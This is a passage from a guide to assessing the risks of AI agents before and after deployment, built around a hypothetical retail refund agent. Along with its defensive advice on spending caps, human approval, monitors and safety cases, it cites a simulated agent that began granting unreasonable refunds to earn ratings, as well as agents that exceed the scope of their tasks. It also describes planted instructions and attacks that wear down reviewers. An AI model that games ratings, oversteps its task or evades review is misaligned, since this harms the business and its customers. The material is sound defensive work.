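If the thieves had an 80% chance of finding another way in, the tool accounts for $1.26 billion of the $6.3 billion loss. If they had a 20% chance, it accounts for $5.04 billion. The tool's share depends mainly on its permissions, which neither Constantin nor Reuters describes in the sentence or so each gives it. Counting the theft as a $6.3 billion AI loss, or as no AI loss, is therefore a guess. A careful record would give the full loss and describe the tool's role separately.

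A retailer assessing an agent before deployment needs to know how much more harm an intruder already in its systems could do because of the agent, not how to divide the blame. For example, someone who stole a developer's login could rewrite the refund policy in the agent's instructions, and the agent would apply the new policy to the next 1,000 customers. Human clerks given the same strange policy would probably ask a manager about it.

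The same comparison matters for everyday mistakes. Clerks also get some refunds wrong, so the effect of using the agent is only the difference between its errors and theirs, although the retailer still pays for all the errors.

### People who never chose to deal with the agent

The executives in Lemkin's database had no say in whether an experimental coding agent could reach their records. Most agents affect some people like this, and a list of users will leave them out. For the refund agent they include:

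- a stranger with the same surname as a customer, whose address ends up in the wrong email
- someone who received the kettle as a gift and has no order number
- a small manufacturer that loses its contract because the agent has recorded too many of its kettles as broken
- the clerks who take over cases from customers the agent has already annoyed.

Many small decisions can also add up to harm for customers and outsiders. IMDA lists biased actions among the main risks of agents, with examples from hiring, grants and the choice of suppliers. A customer loses much less from a biased refund decision than an applicant loses from a biased hiring decision, but an agent makes many more refund decisions.

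Suppose the refund agent gets ten cases a day wrong, four of them by refusing valid claims. Customers who write in imperfect English send 100 of the 1,000 daily emails but receive three of the four wrongful refusals. The overall rate of wrongful refusal is 0.4%, but it is 3% for this group and about 0.1% for everyone else. Over a year, the agent would wrongly refuse 1,095 of this group's claims. At £30 each, that is nearly £33,000 withheld from people who may find it hardest to complain.

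The pattern might interest a lawyer even though no single case would, because it could amount to indirect race discrimination. The retailer won't see the pattern in an average, and probably doesn't record its customers' first language. It can instead give the agent pairs of complaints that state the same facts in fluent and in halting English, and compare the decisions.

The retailer still has to think of language before it can test for it, so it has a practical reason to consult the people affected. European data protection law already requires organisations to seek those people's views, where appropriate, when carrying out a data protection impact assessment. The retailer could talk to customers whose refund claims it has refused, a consumer advice charity, a group that represents disabled people, and its own clerks.

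The retailer would learn more by showing people a refusal the agent has drafted and asking what they would do next than by asking general questions about AI, which tend to produce general opinions. Some might say they would give up, and others that they couldn't find out how to reach a person. A customer on a low income could explain how waiting two weeks for £60 would affect them. The retailer has to ask early enough to change the design, and it should write down what it changed.

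Such conversations reveal kinds of harm, but they are poor evidence of how common each kind is. People who give up easily are also unlikely to agree to take part. Advice charities can partly make up for this because they see many cases, though mostly from people who sought help.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The requirement covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and access to public benefits, but not critical infrastructure.

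Even for those uses, most private companies are exempt. Public bodies have to carry out the assessment, and so do private companies that provide public services. Any other deployer owes one only if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

1. the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
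2. the period and frequency of use
3. the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how people will oversee the system, following the instructions for use
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority. The deployer can build on a data protection impact assessment it has already done, and must update its answers when they are no longer accurate.

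Article 27 does not cover the refund agent, because ordinary refunds are not on the Annex III list. If the agent judged which EU customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, the retailer would have to carry out an assessment, even though it is a private company.

The wording suits an agent with one defined job. It is awkward for a general-purpose assistant, because the first three items essentially require a list of the agent's activities, which is impossible to write for such an agent. For example, a town council that gives its staff an assistant able to read files, write emails and use a browser could hardly say how often they will use it for each purpose, or whom it will affect.

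The term "intended purpose" is a further problem because the Act defines it as the use that the provider intends. A supplier might describe its product as an office assistant and rule out high-risk uses. If a council officer then asks it to rank applications for housing support, the council may have a high-risk use that nobody planned or assessed. The council could also take on the much heavier duties of a provider under Article 25, because it has changed the product's purpose.

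The council can make the article workable by first limiting what the assistant can be used for. It would list the processes in which staff may use the assistant, block its access to the systems behind all other processes, and write an assessment for each listed process that is high-risk. It would update the assessments whenever it added a tool or process. Assessors already limit agents in this way to make them fit older methods, and here too the limits would make the assistant less flexible.

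Article 27 is still useful for agents because it starts from a particular use and the people it affects, so an assessor can't satisfy it with a supplier's benchmark scores. But it requires deployers to describe risks without setting a limit on acceptable risk. It also doesn't require them to consult anyone, although a recital (non-binding explanatory text) suggests involving representatives of the affected groups.

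The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Article 27 does not cover. Deployers already have to meet the data protection rules, which apply to many of the same systems.

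### The average year and the worst one

The retailer can now describe a bad outcome for each of its eight hazards.

| Hazard | A bad outcome | Can anyone undo it? | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in an email | A stranger receives a customer's address | No | That customer |
| Wrong order opened | The refund goes to a stranger's card | Sometimes | The retailer, or the claimant who gives up |
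| Misread refund policy | Weeks of overpayments | Rarely in full | The retailer |
| Valid claim refused | A customer goes without money they need | Yes, if they complain | The customer |
| Refund paid twice | Many double payments during a slow day at the payment service | Sometimes | The retailer |
| Many small false claims | Organised fraud that continues for months | Rarely | The retailer |
| False statement in an order record | The retailer wrongly treats a customer as dishonest | Yes, if someone finds it | The customer |
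| A customer's own agent misleads it | A refund on a false approval | Sometimes | The retailer |

The retailer should record harms like the leaked address separately instead of converting every row into pounds. Pricing the leak would let the retailer offset it against savings on staff, even though the customer gets none of those savings. For such harms, the retailer should decide directly whether it could justify the risk to the person affected.

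For the rows that are mainly about money, it can estimate an annual cost. Suppose ten cases a day go wrong, and each costs the retailer £40 on average, including the staff time to sort it out:

10 × £40 × 365 = £146,000 a year.

The agent pays out about £11 million in refunds a year, so this is a minor problem, at just over 1% of that total. Managers can plan for it and watch it fall as the agent improves.

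Now suppose that a mistaken change to the instructions makes the agent pay £200 on every request, and that this continues for three days over a long weekend. The payment service accepts every refund, because none exceeds the limit. The agent pays out

3 × 1,000 × £200 = £600,000.

Ordinary refunds over those days would have come to 3 × £30,000 = £90,000, so the fault costs £510,000. If the experts put the chance of such a fault at 2% a year, it adds

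0.02 × £510,000 = £10,200

to the expected annual loss.

| | Everyday faults | Runaway fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | Almost certain | 2% |
| Loss when it happens | £146,000 | £510,000 |
| Expected loss per year | £146,000 | £10,200 |

The retailer's total expected loss is £156,200 a year. It would lose £146,000 in 98 years out of 100 and £656,000 in each of the other two, most of it in one weekend.

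Average loss is also a poor guide to where to spend money. Reducing the everyday faults from ten a day to 9.3 would save about as much, on average, as removing the runaway fault. A team that ranked its work by expected loss could spend months on small improvements to the agent's accuracy without ever arranging for someone to check the payments at weekends.

A better estimate of the 2% would not change the expected loss much. At 0.5% the runaway fault would add £2,550 a year, and at 8% it would add £40,800, both small compared with £146,000. But if the probability stays at 2% a year, there is about an 18% chance of at least one such weekend in ten years.

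Whether the retailer can withstand that depends on its finances, which the expected loss doesn't reflect. It would have a bad quarter if it had £5 million in the bank, but might not be able to pay its staff if it had only £300,000. An insurer would also worry that the same fault in a widely used model could hit many retailers in the same weekend.

The loss could exceed £510,000, because that figure is based on a constant 1,000 requests a day. Customers who receive £200 for a cheap kettle may tell their friends, which would increase the number of requests. If 1,000 requests arrived on the first day, 2,000 on the second and 4,000 on the third, the agent would pay out £1.4 million, about £1.3 million more than usual.

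## Testing the safeguards and deciding whether to deploy

The runaway weekend costs £510,000 because the refund agent keeps running until a person stops it. The retailer can add safeguards, but it should find out how much each one reduces the risk before relying on it.

Some safeguards, such as permissions and spending caps, limit what the agent can do whether or not anyone is watching. Others, such as approval and monitoring, work only if a person or another program notices that something is wrong. A tester can check a limit by trying to get past it. Testing approval or monitoring is more like testing the agent itself, because the tester has to measure how often faults are noticed, and that rate can change from one week to the next.

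### Limits that work unattended

Suppose the payment service refuses to pay more than £50,000 in refunds a day. An ordinary day comes to £30,000, so the cap rarely affects normal work. If a bad instruction makes the agent pay £200 on every request, it reaches the cap after 250 cases, or about six hours. Over the three-day weekend it pays out

3 × (£50,000 − £30,000) = £60,000

more than usual, instead of £510,000. Nobody has to be awake for this to work.

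The cap makes the other 750 customers each day wait, and the retailer still owes them about £67,500 in ordinary refunds on top of the £60,000. Valid claims could also reach the cap on a busy day after Christmas. The cap does not stop the ten cases that go wrong on a normal day, because those errors total only £400, far below it.

A cap is easy to test because ordinary software enforces it and should treat the same request the same way every time. The tester doesn't need 300,000 runs, but does need to try every route around the cap:

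- request a £200 refund when the day's total is £49,900
- send many requests at once, so that the service may approve each before it has counted the others
- repeat a request after a restart, or just after midnight
- pay in another form, such as store credit
- use the agent's own login to change the cap.

If any of these succeeds, the retailer has to fix the cap before counting on it.

Restricting agents' permissions greatly reduces some risks but does not affect others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* presents a mathematical model of a task handed between agents eight times. When every agent keeps broad access, 48.7% of tasks include an action outside their scope. Narrowing the permissions at each handoff reduces this to 3.16%, and enforcing them in software reduces it to 0.32%. But in 34% of tasks, the work drifts away from what the user asked for regardless of the permissions.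 These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and do not measure real systems. The pattern is plausible, though, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also concludes that agents can respect their permissions while exceeding the scope of the task.

Another option is to make actions reversible for a while. The retailer could hold each refund for 24 hours before the money leaves, so that staff can cancel a bad batch. This only works if somebody checks the queue. If nobody works on Sunday, Saturday's bad refunds go out a day late. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent and roll back staged actions, since otherwise they can approve but not really intervene. The retailer should test this by marking a batch of dummy refunds as faulty at the weekend and timing how long staff take to cancel it.

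Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability. Many deployers therefore ask a person to approve the agent's actions instead.

### How human approval decays

If clerks spent 30 seconds on each of the refund agent's 1,000 daily cases, the work would take

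1,000 × 30 seconds = 8 hours 20 minutes

a day, without a break. Thirty seconds is also not long to read a complaint, find the order and check the refund policy.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to repeated permission requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

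The exact figures are open to doubt. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no project of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between testers rather than a decline measured in any one tester as they tired. Anthropic published the results while replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly.

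The direction of the result is easier to believe. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests in real use. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure proves little by itself. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

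People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged each action separately approved 96 of 238 of these overreaching actions (40.3%) and blocked the rest.

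Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, about everyday matters such as spending money or deleting something. Anthropic's testers judged commands, often dozens of them. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. A refund clerk would make the same kind of decision as Yan's participants, but would make far more of them than even Anthropic's testers did.

Yan also asked one group to set rules in advance. For each type of action, they could tell the system to go ahead, ask them first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the system asked. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who had set no rules. Unlike the £50,000 cap, an "ask" rule leaves the decision to be made later.

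Even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request that leaves out the important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed the damage in 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge. For example, a request may show a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does.

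A refund clerk could face the same problem. The summary "Kettle broken, refund £30, within policy" may look sensible but describe the wrong customer's order. The clerk needs to see the original email, including any hidden text, next to the order and its earlier refunds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind predicting that attackers will exploit this weakness by wearing reviewers down with requests or producing summaries that look harmless.

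More detail doesn't always help, because the clerk has to understand it. Reid and colleagues point out that a log may be hard to follow even when each entry is readable, and that a model's written reasoning may not match what it then does. They suggest giving reviewers finished cases and asking what happened, why, and where somebody could have stepped in. If experienced clerks can't answer, the records are not good enough for approval to work.

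Human approval can also become less reliable over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent wears down the skills that oversight requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the worse prepared they are when it fails. A clerk who only approves refunds may forget how to assess a claim. The retailer could have clerks decide a random share of cases without seeing the agent's answer, which would keep them in practice and show how often they get refunds wrong.

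More capable models could add to these difficulties. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken as AI advances.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The retailer can test how well its clerks review refunds by planting known errors in their queue. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect.

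1. Prepare 50 faulty cases that cover the known hazards, including wrong orders, hidden instructions and wrongful refusals.
2. Mix them into the normal queue over a month, at different times of day, and make sure that none can lead to a real payment.
3. Count how many the clerks catch, by type of error and by how long each clerk has been working.
4. Give similar cases to clerks who have plenty of time, and compare the results.

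The fourth step, which Reid and colleagues recommend, shows whether clerks miss errors because of the workload or because they can't recognise them at all.

If the clerks catch 35 of the 50, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. If ten faulty cases a day reach them, they would miss about three, with a range of roughly two to four. The overall rate doesn't show how well they catch each type of error. They might catch nearly every double payment but hardly any wrongful refusals.

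The result also helps the retailer decide whether full review is worth the money. Ten faulty cases a day cost the retailer £400. If clerks cost £15 an hour, reviewing every case costs £125 a day. The table assumes that catching a fault avoids its whole cost.

| Share of faults caught | Saving per day | Saving after paying for review |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, the retailer's result | £280 | £155 |
| 13.6%, all the testers at Anthropic | £54 | −£71 |
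| 5%, testers who had seen 50 or more requests | £20 | −£105 |

Review pays for itself if the clerks catch more than about 31% of the faults. In this test they catch well above that share, but they might not if one person worked through the whole queue every day. Customers also benefit when a clerk catches a wrongful refusal, and the table omits most of that benefit.

Planted errors have to be rare, because people who frequently find errors tend to look harder for more. Ten faulty cases in 1,000 is a rate of 1%. Fifty planted cases spread over a month add fewer than two a day, which keeps the queue close to normal. The test is also limited to errors that somebody thought to plant.

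Other measurements take less effort but are harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or for reviewers who disagree with the agent less often over time. Either could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that the agent has improved. Testers can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors, because they know the right answers.

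Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well on it. A clerk who expects a penalty for missing a planted error could reject every doubtful refund, at the customers' expense. The retailer should therefore tell staff that the tests exist, and use poor results to change shifts or screens before it blames anyone. It should also avoid tuning the agent to win more approvals, since that could reward summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

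### Automated monitors

A second program can check the agent's actions without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in human reviewers. Anthropic's check for Claude Code is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

Testing such a monitor means measuring how many harmful actions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. In Anthropic's first published tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real ones in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The retailer should worry about this kind of mistake, because its fraudsters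 will claim that a manager has approved their refunds.

At a 0.4% false alarm rate, a monitor that checked each of the retailer's 1,000 daily decisions would wrongly stop about four, which staff could easily handle. The miss rate is harder to apply to the retailer. A later version of the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, but in Yan's experiment an automated reviewer blocked only about 54% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than the people who judged each action did. The retailer would have to test a monitor on its own faulty refunds.

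It is tempting to combine two imperfect safeguards and multiply their miss rates. If clerks miss 30% of faults and a monitor misses 17%, both together should miss

0.30 × 0.17 ≈ 5%.

Adding a human reviewer to an automated check helps only if the two miss different things. The experiment with paid testers allows a rough test of this. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused only six. Adding human review would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

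A likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look reasonable to both people and language models. A spending cap fails for other reasons, since it applies whether or not a refund looks reasonable. The retailer would therefore probably gain more by backing up a cap with a monitor than by backing up a monitor with a clerk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

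### Likelihood-severity matrices

After testing its safeguards, the retailer needs a way to decide from the results whether to deploy the agent. The most familiar tool is the likelihood-severity matrix. GovTech Singapore's fact-checking team used one, rating each risk's likelihood and severity from one to five and multiplying the two ratings.

Suppose a severity of 1 means a loss under £1,000, 4 means £100,000 to £500,000, and 5 means more than that. A likelihood of 2 means a 1% to 10% chance in a year, and 5 means almost certain. The refund agent's money hazards then look like this:

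| Hazard | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong refund, costing £40 | 5 × 1 | 5 | £146,000 |
| The runaway fault, costing £510,000 | 2 × 5 | 10 | £10,200 |
| A year of wrong refunds, costing £146,000 | 5 × 4 | 20 | £146,000 |

The first and last rows describe the same errors and differ only in the unit the assessor chose. Depending on that choice, everyday errors are rated either half or twice as serious as the runaway fault.

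In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. The ratings are least trustworthy when the common hazards are mild and the rare ones severe, as they are for the refund agent. Cox found that in such cases a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

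A matrix is still a quick way to get an engineer, a fraud investigator and a manager to discuss the same list, and they can safely use it to drop hazards that are both rare and trivial. Problems arise when people treat the product of two rough ratings as a measurement. For example, the fact-checking team used a threshold that excluded a hazard that later became one of the team's main concerns.

### Scoring schemes for agents

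Two newer schemes try to rate agents specifically. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, ask an assessor to score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. (GovTech's framework has the same initials but is a different method.) The dimensions are autonomy, decision scope, knock-on effects over time, authority to act, reach into other systems, the scale of possible harm, memory, reversibility, control over other agents, data sensitivity, the risk from combining data, and the routes by which data can leave. The scores determine one of three tiers:

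- Tier 1 (low risk): every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 3 (high risk): any dimension scores 3, or people can only observe the agent.

Tier 2 calls for controls such as an off switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation and perhaps approval by the board.

The average does not affect the tier under these rules. If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1. A single 2 is enough for Tier 2, and a single 3 is enough for Tier 3. Liu and colleagues believe that no number of low-risk features should offset one high-risk feature, though they acknowledge that this may look too strict.

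Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, rate individual actions and combine the scores by averaging. An assessor or a language model gives the action a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each dimension of risk, such as privacy, in each relevant context. Each context has a weight *p* within its dimension, and each dimension has a weight *u*:

γ = Σ *u* × (Σ *p* × *s*).

The inner sum covers the contexts within one dimension, and the outer sum covers the dimensions. Dividing γ by the total of the *u* weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score out of 100. The paper's example gives 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to industry-specific ones and 10% to action-specific ones. Under its sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 is approved automatically, one that scores from 30 to 60 gets added safeguards, and one that scores above 60 goes to a person.

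An average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a refund request contains planted instructions, so it scores the maximum of 1.0 on the action-specific part, but only 0.2 on the rest:

100 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0) = 28.

AURA's sample thresholds would approve it automatically. But AURA also measures how far the risk is concentrated in one place, and that score would be 48 out of 100 here. The paper recommends a targeted review when the overall score is low but the risk is this concentrated. It gives no cut-off, so the deployer has to choose one.

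Neither paper tests whether its ratings are right. Liu and colleagues apply their scheme to typical agents, using scores they call illustrative. Satta Chiris and Mishra work through one sample case, where a web agent tries to sign a user up for an account. The case scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the user's email address and identity. Two more points would have sent the case to a person, yet they warn that language models can respond differently to statements that mean the same thing. They list benefits such as fewer unintended registrations, but report no measurements.

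In a proper validation, several assessors would score the same agents separately to see whether their scores agree. Researchers would then follow the agents for a year or two to see whether the ones with higher ratings caused more harm.

### Rating the refund agent

The retailer could start from Liu and colleagues' example of an agent that carries out transactions. They score it 2 for autonomy, memory and data sensitivity, and 1 for everything else. The total is 15 and the average is 1.25, which puts the agent in Tier 2.

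One of those scores is hard to defend. The example gets 1 for authority to act, but the scheme's definitions reserve a 1 for agents that only read or advise, and give a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". The refund agent sends money. The table changes only this score:

| Authority to act | Reason | Total | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The paper's own example uses it | 15 | 1.25 | 2 |
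| 2 | The £200 limit means that the authority isn't full | 16 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 | The agent makes payments without approval | 17 | 1.42 | 3 |

The agent is the same in all three rows, but whether it needs outside validation depends on how the word "full" is interpreted. Tier 3 seems the better reading. The definitions also assign a 3 for the scale of possible harm to anything public-facing, which includes the refund agent.

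The £50,000 cap is the retailer's best safeguard against a runaway fault, but the agent would be in Tier 3 with or without it, because none of the twelve dimensions measures how much money the agent could lose.

The scheme also produces some odd results. Of the paper's seven typical agents, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. An agent that only answers questions is in Tier 3 if it handles regulated data, while the one that makes payments is in Tier 2.

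Scores are still useful despite these problems. A company with 200 agents can't examine them all closely at once, and an hour of scoring may help it decide where to start. Every team answers the same questions, and a colleague can challenge a written score more easily than a general impression. Liu and colleagues' strict rule suits this initial screening because examining a safe agent is a less serious mistake than overlooking a dangerous one.

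An average score of 1.42 is less precise than it looks, because it comes from twelve judgements on a three-point scale. The scores may not be consistent either if two teams read the same definition differently, and Liu and colleagues list this subjectivity as a main limitation. A company can reasonably use a score to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets, but should not use it to decide whether the agent is safe enough to launch.

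### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases. The argument starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. For the refund agent, the overall claim might be that it can safely pay refunds of up to £200 for the next three months.

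| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway fault can't pay out more than £20,000 a day above the usual total | Attempts to get past the £50,000 cap | Testers may have missed a route |
| Staff can stop payments within an hour | Unannounced drills, including one at 3 am on a Sunday | Staff may be slower in a real emergency |
| No more than ten cases a day go wrong | Test runs, and a trial on real cases | Customers' complaints may change |
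| Clerks catch most of the faults they review | 35 of 50 planted errors caught | Nobody planted the unexpected ones |
| The agent doesn't send one customer's details to another | 3,000 clean test runs | It could still happen once a day |

The last claim isn't good enough, because a leak a day would be unacceptable. The retailer would do better to change the design than to add more test runs. If every reply used fixed wording, with blanks only for the item and the amount, the agent couldn't include anyone's address. Testers could then check that replies stick to this format instead of estimating how often the agent leaks an address. The replies would be less helpful, but preventing leaks is probably worth it.

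This could easily have gone unnoticed with a matrix or a tier. Liu and colleagues' scheme would rate the customers' data 2 or 3 and recommend stronger controls. The safety case shows which claim lacks support, and therefore what to fix.

Safety cases can be unreliable because the people who prepare them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger. He found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

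The retailer can reduce this danger by asking someone outside the project to argue that the agent is unsafe, and by giving that person time to run tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who benefit from an agent's output should not approve that output. By the same reasoning, a manager whose bonus depends on launching by Christmas shouldn't be the only one to approve the launch.

Writing a safety case takes far longer than filling in a score sheet. It is also hard to prove that safety cases prevent accidents, because industries that require them usually have strict inspections too. Safety cases suit the few agents that could do serious harm, and a score is a sensible way to identify them.

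### The decision

Whatever method is used, someone must still judge how much risk is acceptable. GovTech Singapore offers no standard template for this step because the answer depends so much on the use. It suggests asking in which situations harm could occur despite the controls, and what the controls' limitations are.

For the money hazards, the retailer can compare its position with and without the cap:

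| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | £156,200 | £147,200 |
| Loss in a year with a runaway fault | £656,000 | £206,000 |

The cap saves only £9,000 a year on average, but a firm with £300,000 in the bank could survive the bad year only with the cap.

The harm to customers needs a separate decision. Ten wrong cases a day may be acceptable if clerks got 15 wrong, but not if most of the agent's errors involve wrongly refusing people who write in imperfect English.

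The managers can also approve a limited deployment. On this evidence, they could reasonably let the agent start with the cap and the fixed replies in place, but with only 100 cases a day and a clerk approving every refund. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take 50 minutes a day, which two people could share without losing concentration. The agent would be allowed to pay small refunds by itself only after it had made the same decisions on paired complaints in fluent and halting English, and after somebody had successfully switched it off at 3 am on a Sunday.

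## Keeping the assessment valid after deployment

The retailer's managers approved one version of the refund agent for one job, based on the evidence they had at the time. That approval may no longer be valid if the supplier replaces the model, a developer adds a tool, or fraudsters find a trick that works.

### How an approval goes out of date

Suppliers retire models on their own schedule. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models in September 2025 and went back to them a year later. The suppliers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. OpenAI still offered the fourth, but in October 2026 it announced a shutdown in January 2027, giving three months' notice when its stated policy was six. None of the supplier contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model.

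Users may also not notice when a provider replaces the model behind a name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Some changes in behaviour come from the agent's own work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings customers gave. In tests every ten rounds, its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. This was one simulation with ten test queries, so the timing means little, but the result is a good reason for the retailer to limit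 its agent's memory to the current case.

Customers and staff change too. If clerks start forwarding complaints from wholesale buyers, the agent will judge wholesale orders, which no test included, even though nobody has changed the software.

### Small changes with measurable effects

Claude Code got worse in spring 2026 while its underlying models stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

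- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with little record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The company fixed this on 10 April.
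- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation. The bug had also passed human and automated code review. A deployer that tracked only the model's name would have had no record of these changes.

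Replacing the model can change an agent's behaviour even if everything else stays the same. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same role, memory and rules, and put them in workplace scenarios where someone pressed them to break a rule. Over 5,760 runs, every model said beforehand that it would comply. With the standard role and memory, the models actually complied in 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8% of runs. Two of the three possible swaps changed compliance by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, which was more than it varied between repeat runs of one model. The smaller difference only just passed the statistical test, and the models chose from listed options instead of using real tools. The experiment still shows why asking a new model whether it will follow the refund policy is a poor test.

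### Fixing the model version

The retailer can ask for a dated version of the model instead of a general name that the supplier may redirect to another version. This costs almost nothing, and Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine suppliers they examined offered versioned names.

Using a dated version of a model doesn't keep everything about its behaviour fixed. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated OpenAI model in September 2025 and September 2026, asking it to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The pattern of bias changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). For example, an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. The evidence is only suggestive, because no single change passed the strictest test and Facchini's 2025 records don't include the model name that the service returned. But a change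 in behaviour is plausible, since OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure can alter a model's output.

A fixed model version also keeps its old weaknesses. If the supplier trains later versions to resist a new kind of planted instruction, the refund agent won't have that protection while fraudsters share the technique. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much security deployers lose this way, and newer models are not always harder to attack. The retailer can run the same attacks on its current version and the newer one and compare the results. It should hold only the model fixed, and keep installing security updates for the harness, the tools and the payment software.

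Eventually the supplier withdraws the fixed version, sometimes with little warning. Facchini records that Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026 and that Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter. The retailer therefore needs a fallback it has already tested, even if that is only a rota of clerks.

### Reassessing after a change

Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, recommend reviewing the impact of every modification. This is practical only if most reviews are short, so IMDA suggests matching the depth of the review to the risk. The retailer could use this table:

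| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, a wider permission, or memory between cases | Full reassessment | It creates hazards nobody has looked for |
| A higher refund limit or daily cap, or less human approval | Full reassessment | A failure could cost more |
| A new use, such as wholesale orders or instalment credit | Full reassessment | It affects different people and may bring new legal duties |
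| A leaked address or a runaway fault | Full reassessment | The earlier assessment missed or misjudged something |
| A new model or model version | Repeat all the tests | The hazards are mostly the same, but their likelihoods may differ |
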